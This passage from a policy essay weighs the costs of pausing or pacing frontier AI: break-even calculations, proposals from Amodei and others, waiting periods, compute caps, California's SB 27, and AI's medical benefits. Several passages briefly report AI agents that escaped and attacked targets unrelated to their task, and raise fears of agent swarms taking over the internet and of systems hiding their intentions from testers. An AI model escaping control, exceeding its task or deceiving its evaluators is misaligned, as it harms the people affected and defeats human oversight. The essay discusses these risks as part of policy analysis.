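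Bostrom also leaves out future generations, which he says he may treat in later work. The omission is striking because he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of choosing a narrow question that leads to a reckless answer while leaving himself room to disown that answer. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction in his title and says that the models do not settle policy. But a government that cares about its citizens' unborn grandchildren cannot use these models to set a launch date, because they leave those grandchildren out.

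Häggström also objects that most living people do not try to maximise their expected years of life. Häggström guesses that the average person, offered a thousand-year life in return for a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would find even a 1% chance absurd. This is a guess, not a survey result. If it is right, opponents of a pause face the difficulty that many voters would not take risks to get much longer lives, the benefit that makes delay look most deadly in the moral argument.

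Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier AI launch, because they are less able to wait and have less to lose. A government that gave priority to the worst off would therefore move faster. But he grants that an old person may prefer to go slowly for the sake of a grandchild, so a politician cannot use age alone to predict how somebody will vote.

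Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Yudkowsky adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. This is a fair objection to people who speak for patients without consulting them, but it also applies to a pause, because nobody has asked patients whether they would give up the possible cure.

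### How much safety a year has to buy

A simpler calculation avoids most of Bostrom's assumptions. It is only an illustration, but it shows what the two sides need to disagree about.

About 62 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. If a pause delays by one year a technology that would prevent a share s of all deaths, the delay leads to 62 million × s more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk that the pause removes saves 82 million lives on average. Lives lost and saved are equal when the year of delay cuts extinction risk by 0.76 × s percentage points.

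A year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.76 points if the technology would prevent every death (s = 1), but only by 0.15 points if it would prevent a fifth of deaths (s = 0.2). The table shows how these figures change when other losses count.

| What counts | Cut needed per year of delay, s = 1 | Cut needed per year of delay, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive today | 0.76 points | 0.15 points |
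| Years of life, if a cure adds 10 years and extinction takes 40 | 0.19 points | 0.04 points |
| Lives of people alive today and of 82 billion future people | 0.07 points | 0.01 points |

Counting years of life favours a pause if the technology cures diseases but does not affect ageing, since most of the people it saves are old and would soon die of something else. Counting years makes almost no difference if the technology ends ageing. A person who dies during the delay then loses the same very long life as a person who dies in a catastrophe, so the first row applies.

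The weight given to future people makes the biggest difference. Someone who counts them fully can justify a long pause with a tiny reduction in risk, while someone who doesn't count them at all needs a much larger reduction. The 82 billion in the last row is only ten times the present population, and that many people would be born within several centuries at recent birth rates.

For someone who counts only people alive today, the value of s can determine whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and a five-year pause would reduce it to 9%. If s = 1, the pause would need to reduce the risk by 3.8 percentage points to break even, so it would lose more lives than it saved. If s = 0.2, it would need to reduce the risk by only 0.76 points, so it would be narrowly worthwhile.

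People who say that delay kills tend to assume a value close to 1, but there are several reasons to think it is lower. Doctors doubt that AI will cure cancer as quickly as some technologists expect. A discovery also saves few lives if patients cannot get it. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although drugs can cure most cases. Bostrom assumes that everyone alive after a successful launch would have the full 1,400-year life expectancy, which would require somebody to provide the treatments in every country, whatever people there could pay. Finally, only the additional benefit of more capable general-purpose models counts, and Yudkowsky expects gene therapies, cancer vaccines and specialised AI to go on saving lives without superintelligence.

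But opponents of a pause also have good reason to question whether it would make AI safer. A pause that fails to do so saves nobody, and a badly designed one could do harm. Bostrom lists some of the ways: work could move to less careful countries, officials could add paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers, or companies could resume with years of accumulated chips and methods and make a sudden leap. If a pause raised the risk of extinction, no value of s would justify it.

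In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) takes these dangers seriously and still favours trying to build the ability to slow down. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking personally. He argues that in some realistic cases people will survive only if they restrain AI, and that an opponent who admits this but refuses all restraint is planning to die in those cases. This is a strong argument for being able to pause but a weaker one for pausing today, because someone can want the option and still think it is too early to use it.

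### Whether a pause would ever end

All these calculations assume that a pause ends on schedule. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued against an indefinite pause but was unsure about a brief one. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He accepted that some moratoria end quickly, such as the voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974. But after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. The United States never banned new nuclear plants, yet its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, which Barnett attributed partly to regulators who kept tightening the rules.

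Barnett expected officials to extend a pause on AI by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, since a dangerous system might hide its intentions from its testers. Chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so each year lifting it would allow a larger jump in ability, and officials would have more reason to wait. People worried about their jobs might also want to keep the pause after the safety case for it had weakened. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, and so prefer to wait. By the time they are old, younger people with the same preference have replaced them.

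Advocates who promise voters a short delay have some allies who hope for a long one. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a global pause "hopefully lasting decades" and says that people might use the time to "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the worry about losing AI's benefits is misplaced. Grace compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. Grace argues that if AI is as wonderful as its backers say, people will not forget about it, and that the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little. Grace is probably right that a pause would not last forever. But that is less reassuring to a 70-year-old than to humanity as a whole, because most people that age would die before a thirty-year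 pause ended.

The argument about permanence is also hard to reconcile with the argument about benefits. The more people stood to gain from advanced AI, the harder they would press their governments to resume, and the more tempted each government would be to leave the agreement. Barnett recognized this and compared a country that broke the pause to a tax haven, which grows rich by refusing to cooperate. He concluded that only something like a world government, with very intrusive surveillance, could sustain a pause for many decades. A pause might collapse early or last too long, but lasting too long would require much better enforcement than governments usually manage.

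Some recent proposals include conditions for ending a pause. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If China seems determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it can without falling behind. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company, which would start training again if its example did not persuade others. Both plans address the fear of losing a race, but they offer little reassurance to someone who fears a permanent ban, because the pause ends only if other developers refuse to join.

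A successful pause would end through a procedure for approving new models. Carlsmith calls this "green-lighting" and thinks it is harder to arrange than a simple halt. Inspectors from rival countries might need to see one another's algorithms before they could agree that a system was safe. A treaty that imposed a halt but left approvals for later would have no working way to end the pause, which is what Barnett and Bostrom fear. Negotiators may still be tempted to sign one.

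### Whether the money would come back

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that progress might not resume even if a pause ended on time. On this view, the only two basic forces driving AI forward are Moore's law (the long-run tendency of computer chips to improve) and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum, frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a period of scarce funding like those AI research went through in the 1970s and 1980s. Progress would then depend only on the slow improvement of chips.

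If a two-year pause led to a ten-year winter, the delay would be twelve years instead of two. By the break-even calculation, that delay would have to cut extinction risk by 9 percentage points with s = 1, or by 1.8 points with s = 0.2, to be worthwhile. Safety researchers would also have the extra ten years, but many of them work for the companies that would be short of money.

There are good reasons to expect a milder outcome. A company can stop making its models more capable and still earn money from the ones it has. Under Irving's plan, staff keep their jobs by moving from capability research to alignment and product work. Wolajacy's two forces also leave out better training methods. A winter would slow research on those methods without erasing what people had already learned. Investors who believed that a safe superintelligence was possible and legal would have a strong reason to return,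 as investors returned to internet companies after the crash of 2000.

Share prices depend on the models investors expect as well as on today's sales, so a credible announcement of a pause could reduce people's savings the same day. No patient would lose an existing treatment that day, and nobody would be able to see the catastrophe that the pause might have prevented. Although the moral claim is about people who might die years from now because of the delay, the political claim may depend more on money that voters already have.

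Companies that build products on frontier models have their own reason to object to a pause, since it would withhold the stronger models they have planned for. Some in business also oppose much milder policies. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, by the technology executive Ravi Kumar S (TIME, 28 September 2026), argues against even slowing frontier development. Advocates of a pause would face this opposition from the start, when the losses to business would already be visible and no one could yet measure the gain in safety.

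## The case for narrower restrictions

Governments could slow or block only the most dangerous AI work, rather than halting all progress or leaving it alone. Amodei is the best-known advocate of this approach, and his company would have to obey the rules he proposes. He argued for it in two essays, in September and November 2026.

### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

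Amodei still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and gives two reasons. Progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

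Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Nobody would have to stop training models, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast".

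Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down now, but it supports a two-year pause as much as it supports pacing.

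The leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei's call within two days (Gibson). Mark Zuckerberg has also suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht (2026) remarks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that cynics could find this shift convenient for a company that is better at selling mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

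Whatever its legal merits, the suit presents the objection about lost benefits as a customer's complaint. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to give customers less, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. A law that bound every company would avoid most of this problem, because companies would not need to agree on anything with their rivals.

### Three reasons not to pause

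Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines such a law. It also gives three reasons not to go further and pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely.

The argument that authoritarian states would get ahead counts against a pause by democracies alone. If every country stopped, none could get ahead, so the argument counts against a global pause only if China would refuse to join or would cheat. But Amodei's plan also needs China's cooperation eventually. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes the deal in his first essay, which includes testing before release and a speed limit on self-improvement. Inspectors might find this deal harder to check than a pause, since they can recognise idle chips more easily than they can tell permitted work from forbidden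 work.

Slowing down alone is less risky for the United States than stopping alone. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that it would keep this advantage while going slower. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

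The second reason, the benefits, counts against any delay, including the one Amodei wants. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, so he has to believe that is enough time. That makes the third reason the most important. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice, and argues that careful developers can make the risks "very small". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

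Critics doubt this claim most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an international deal. Both sides accept that more time helps, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs. Pacing might be enough if it needs a year or two, but can only be a first step if it needs ten.

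### Testing, and the power to block a model

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly in them. His testing system would work like this:

1. A developer trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power.
2. A government agency or an authorised private body tests it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
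3. If the tests reveal an unacceptable risk, the government can block the release. It may do so only because of those four risks, and the law includes protections against political favouritism.
4. The developer promptly reports any serious incident in the same four areas.

The second essay extends the blocking power to training and to companies' internal use of their models. This closes an important gap, because an unreleased model can escape, as the OpenAI agents did, or help build its successor.

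Testing delays a model's release a little if it passes, and until the developer has fixed it if it fails. Amodei would also try to recover some of the lost time. He worries that regulators will delay AI's applications too much, and notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to win American or European approval. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in place of some trial patients. If these changes saved a year, they would more than make up for a delay of a few months to the model that found the drug. The reforms don't require stronger models, so advocates of a full pause could offer them to voters too.

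A restriction aimed at one dangerous ability can also take away all of a model's beneficial uses. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from one of them, Fable 5. According to LawAI, this effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions of this kind. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature, but would still rather leave them to the government than to companies with a financial stake in the outcome.

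### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts only the developer's own research, so a hospital could use a new model on the day of its release while the developer's researchers were still working with the old one. Amodei would let a qualified agency substantially extend the initial period of 60 to 90 days.

In practice, regulators would need to know when the clock starts and what staff may do before it runs out. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a version of the rule in detail:

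- During training, the developer saves a copy of the model and sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies exactly that copy.
- For the next 10 days, staff may use the copy only for safety testing. Legislators could later raise the limit to as much as 90 days, because some faults take a long time to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together.
- The developer may keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule stopped training too, companies would have a reason to save and test fewer copies.
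- In an emergency, the auditor can release one copy early, for example to fight a harmful model that is already causing damage.

This version is stricter than Amodei's in one way, since it stops staff from using the new model for any ordinary work, not just AI research.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reads the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest such sale on record.

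The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, unimpressed, changes the second figure to 85.

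### Caps on computing power

Larsen and Dean would enforce a cap on the computing power used to make models more capable by having each company log every job its chips run, label each one as capability work or other work, and publish audited totals, perhaps every two weeks. The reports would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects the company had labeled as other work.

Waiting periods also require keeping track of chips because, as Lifland points out, a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

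The hard part is deciding what counts as capability work. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that many cases are borderline. Training a model to detect its own mistakes, for example, would probably improve both capability and safety. Counting such work towards the cap would discourage some useful safety research, but excluding it would make it easy for companies to disguise capability research as safety research. Leicht thinks such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

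A cap improves service for customers now but delays later models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines the opposite trade-off, in which a company diverts computing power from customers to safety research. Customers get less service today, but the next models arrive on time.

In Gan's economic model, moving customers' computing power to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. But if they are roughly right, companies could become much safer without delaying future cures. People who already use AI would bear the sacrifice, and they would notice it immediately.

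### Banning full self-improvement, or pointing AI at cancer

A simple ban on recursive self-improvement would cover too much, though many people who worry about it want one. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. AI cannot do this yet, though he thinks it may be able to soon.

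His waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two, because it breaks the loop each time a new model arrives. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a freeze, which would draw that line more firmly. Regulators would choose a level of ability, and companies could not use models above it for AI research. They could still sell those models to a drug company or a university. But a freeze has no built-in end, so it could delay later benefits for much longer than a 90-day wait.

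In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Joel Thayer (2026), a columnist for the conservative website Townhall, proposes shifting AI's focus from improving itself to curing cancer. This is politically shrewd because it offers voters a cure instead of asking them to wait for one. It could also appeal to conservatives who would never support a pause.

Despite the title, the proposal would probably slow frontier AI development, because companies have a limited number of researchers and chips, and any they moved to cancer research would no longer be available for building the next model. In effect, the proposal would cap AI research and specify where the spare resources went.

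Its weakness is that developers may not be able to separate the two goals. If cancer researchers needed a model with better scientific reasoning, a developer would have to improve a general-purpose model, which would bring back the danger the proposal was supposed to avoid. If existing models were good enough, the researchers might instead lack laboratory results and trial patients, which more chips would not provide. The proposal works best if cancer research can use much more computing power without needing a stronger model.

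### How much time the restrictions buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several of these restrictions would slow AI down. Lifland published the first three estimates in the table on 1 December 2026, and Larsen and Dean published the last one two weeks earlier.

| Restriction | Estimated delay | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | The next model may arrive weeks later |
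| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | New models at once, later ones slightly delayed |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | New models at once, later ones delayed by months |
| 15% cap on computing power for AI research | About a year for the intelligence explosion | More service now, later models delayed by about a year |

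The estimates for waiting periods are medians from a forecasting model with a very wide range of outcomes. For the 60- to 90-day period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, and calls this generous. A rule that covered only major new models, as Amodei's wording suggests, would have less effect. The 14-day figures assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of very fast progress. Lifland thinks the figure for pretraining is slightly too low.

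The delay also depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results are not independent evidence that the model's assumptions are right.

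The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best older model, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The delays can still be longer than the wait, probably because a 60-day-old model falls further behind as progress speeds up. Delaying one pretraining run slows progress even less, because the company can keep looking for better methods until training starts and then use them.

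Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk. By a rough extrapolation from their figures, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months or more. The AI Futures Project had suggested in August that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

The mildest restrictions tend to gain the least time, and for the most ambitious benefits this is almost unavoidable. If superintelligence would cure ageing, a rule that delays superintelligence by 126 days also delays the cure by 126 days. If the technology would prevent every death, the break-even calculation for a pause implies that this delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 0.76 points for a full year. A short delay needs a smaller reduction in risk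 to justify it, but it also gives researchers less time to make AI safer.

For benefits that need only a slightly better model, the design of a rule matters a great deal. Anthropic's pretraining delay could make customers wait six weeks for the next model while delaying dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A 60-day waiting period delays those capabilities much longer and lets customers have each new model immediately. If the aim is to gain time with the least harm to users, the waiting period is clearly better. The case for the pretraining delay has to rest on the security work that staff did in the meantime.

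Advocates of pacing have several replies to the objection that it gains too little time. Larsen and Dean agree that a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or even the full halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice for a longer one. According to elifland and romeo, governments should ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, which works better over the longer term. A waiting period also gives testers a fixed time with each new model before it can influence the next one, a benefit that isn't reflected in the total delay.

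Leicht considers a pause a blunder, but argues that some pacing now could serve people who want AI to advance quickly by preventing a much harsher crackdown later. If progress frightens politicians and they have no careful way to slow it, they may shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

The main weakness in these replies is that they rely on somebody to tighten the rules later. Legislators might pass a mild rule, decide they had dealt with the problem and move on. But they are much more likely to pass a mild rule than a strict one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and foreign AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest American state bills had failed while modest ones, close to what companies already did, had become law.

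### A bill in California

On 8 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more ambitious bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a computing cap with a waiting period. Both would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. During the wait, a company could keep training and testing a new model, sell it to customers, and use it for safety and security work.

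Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of the organisations sponsoring it. They think that, quite optimistically, it might buy a year or so, but they also list ways in which it could fail:

- **Smaller models:** The limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company could do its research with a new model just below that line, which might already be better than the older, larger models that the rule would let it use.
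- **Outside research:** Start-ups could use the newest models for AI research without any wait, and their discoveries might find their way back to the large companies.
- **Late checks:** Independent verification of companies' computing figures would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.
- **Timing:** Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is May 2027, one month after the rules would take effect.

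The bill leaves blank the size of the cap and the length of the wait. Legislators will have to fill in both numbers, and so decide how many months of progress they are willing to ask voters to give up.

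## How far gains in health, energy and food depend on more capable models

If a pause left existing models running, it would delay only the benefits that need a better general-purpose model than those available when the pause began. Opponents of a pause tend to count nearly everything AI might do for medicine, energy and farming as lost, while advocates tend to count very little of it.

### Three groups of benefits

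Hospitals, utilities and farmers can get some of the promised gains by using existing models more widely and building better applications on them. Other gains could come from specialised AI trained for one job on one kind of data, such as protein structures or weather records. The remaining gains need a more capable general-purpose model, and only these are lost in a pause.

| Field | Existing general models | Specialised AI | More capable general models |
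|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Second opinions on a diagnosis, clinical notes, trial reports | Protein structures, design of drug molecules | Working out what causes a disease and which treatment would stop it |
| Energy | Help with permits and grid-connection studies | Control of fusion plasmas, screening of new materials, wind forecasts | Reactor designs and battery chemistries that nobody has thought of |
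| Food | Advice to farmers by phone, in their own language | Monsoon forecasts, pest detection, crop breeding | Redesigned crops, such as cereals that need no nitrogen fertiliser |

Whether a pause would block the gains in the middle column depends on how the law defines the models it stops. Lam and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained the weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips, using roughly 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues would let anyone train a model below about that level without permission. But ESM3, which Hayes and colleagues (2025) built to design proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴, the draft agreement's upper limit. A successor would need an exemption, and the United States or China might have a reason to veto it, since a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. The Sanders-Casar bill sets its threshold ten times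 higher and would not restrict a model of that size.

The sorting also goes out of date. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause, a careful observer would have put the diagnosis of very rare diseases in the last column, but it now belongs in the first. If that pause had begun and lasted until today, doctors would still be working with GPT-4, and few people would know which benefits the pause had prevented.

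### Cancer within a decade

The boldest recent promise concerns medicine. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The company's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which describes AI as "potentially curing" such diseases, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?*

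Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, drug executives and other doctors objected that AI cannot bypass drug development, clinical trials and approval. *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026), in the Spanish medical outlet Redacción Médica, describes the forecast as a prophecy that sounds hollow to scientists. Reporting from a health-technology conference a week later, Longworth (2026) answers "probably not" in *Will AI cure cancer?*, but adds that AI could change how doctors fight the disease.

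A rough calculation supports the doctors. Suppose that trials and approval take eight years, which is fairly typical, and that a company began looking for a cancer drug on the day the video came out. If AI helped it find a promising molecule in 12 to 18 months, the drug would reach patients between November 2035 and May 2036, at most a year before Amodei's deadline. This estimate leaves out the animal safety studies that come before human trials. It also assumes that the drug works, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Even a successful drug would not eliminate cancer, which is hundreds of diseases.

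Amodei argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that highly effective drugs would get through trials much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect any effect. His argument is reasonable for late-stage cancer, where a strong effect shows within months. It is much weaker for Alzheimer's, because doctors may have to treat people years before they have symptoms. AHEAD 3-45, a current prevention trial that began in 2020, treats each participant for about four years, and more capable models would not let researchers observe the four-year results any sooner.

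In the essay, Amodei's five to ten years began only once "powerful AI" had arrived, a condition missing from his sentence in the video, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most fields and working as millions of copies. By his own account, then, his forecast for cancer belongs in the third group, and a pause would delay it. The essay also set a different goal for each of the four diseases.

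Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If Amodei's forecast is correct, each year of pause would eventually lead to about 10 million more deaths from cancer alone, and advocates of a pause would be dishonest to call that loss small. In the break-even calculation, a year's delay would then have to cut extinction risk by about 0.12 percentage points. If Lauterbach is right, far less would be lost over the next ten years, because the cures would not have come in that time anyway.

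Amodei made the forecast while selling shares, which is a reason to discount it, though he has said similar things for years. The forecast is also in tension with his own policy. He expects to end cancer in under ten years but still asks for a slowdown of a year or two, so he must think the extra safety is worth millions of lives. That view is defensible, and supporters of a full pause make the same argument for a delay of a different length.

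### Diagnosis with the models that exist

There is already evidence that AI can improve diagnosis. In October 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. Earlier medical AI mostly received all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), so it didn't have to decide what to ask, which is the hardest part of a doctor's job.

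The test went like this, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*:

1. The system receives a short summary of a real patient's case that does not give away the diagnosis.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. A second AI model, which has the full case file, returns the real result, or makes up a realistic one if the file contains none.
3. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a third model grades it against the true one on a scale of 1 to 5, and counts a 4 or 5 as correct.
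4. The researchers also add up what the tests would have cost.

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors working alone correctly diagnosed 36% when they could consult textbooks and websites, and 22% without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

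MAI-DxO is an application in the strict sense, a set of instructions that makes one general-purpose model play five doctors. One lists the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks the reasoning. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, retells the case of a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disorders and gave a vague answer. With the five roles, the system connected the patient's bleeding gums to a stomach operation and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

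The study also measures something few others do: how much of a medical gain comes from the application and how much from the underlying model. The table uses the hard-case scores that Begeek reports in *DxO* (2026).

| Underlying model | Score alone | Score with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |

These results support both sides of the debate over a pause. The five roles added 23 points to the weakest model's score and 15 to the newest model's without any new training, so a pause would leave plenty of room for this kind of improvement. The roles made almost no difference on the emergency cases, however. GPT-5 alone also beat the smaller model with all five roles by ten points, which shows that a better model can bring large gains. But GPT-5.5 alone did worse than its predecessor, so a newer model is not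 better for every use. Even a perfect successor could add only 13 points to the best score in the table.

Cost may matter more to a hospital than the last few points of accuracy. GPT-5 alone ordered about $8,400 of tests per case, while doctors who could look things up ordered about $4,700. 字母榜 reports that a budget-limited version of MAI-DxO spent about $2,200 and was still right 81% of the time.

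Doctors do not yet know whether any of this helps patients. The cases were simulations, and the human competitors were generalists working alone, although in real life a specialist or a team would handle cases this hard. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them independently. Google has tried its own system, AMIE, at the same hospital with 98 patients, who described their symptoms to it before an appointment while a doctor supervised. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports a separate study in *Science*, which found that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed doctors on a range of reasoning tasks, including real emergency cases.

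So hospitals already have access to this ability but have hardly begun to use it. More than 100,000 clinicians use Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, mostly to write notes and letters. To improve diagnosis with AI, hospitals need trials, rules on liability, connections to patient records and doctors who trust the answers. A two-year pause would stop none of this work, and hospitals would start with better models than those in the table, which are already out of date.

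### What two years would cost a drug

Rentosertib, the most advanced drug to come from AI, did not need a frontier model. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used one specialised program to choose a target protein and another to design a molecule that blocks it. This work took 18 months and was finished before ChatGPT existed. According to MedPath, the company says its 22 drug candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months to reach this stage, compared with the usual two and a half to four years.

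The first evidence that rentosertib works came in June 2025, from a trial led by PUMCH that gave 71 patients at 22 centres in China either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks (PUMCH, *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*). Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*), while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 less. This is promising for a disease in which lung function normally only declines, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so chance could explain much of the difference. The investigators called for longer trials in more varied patients (AJMC).

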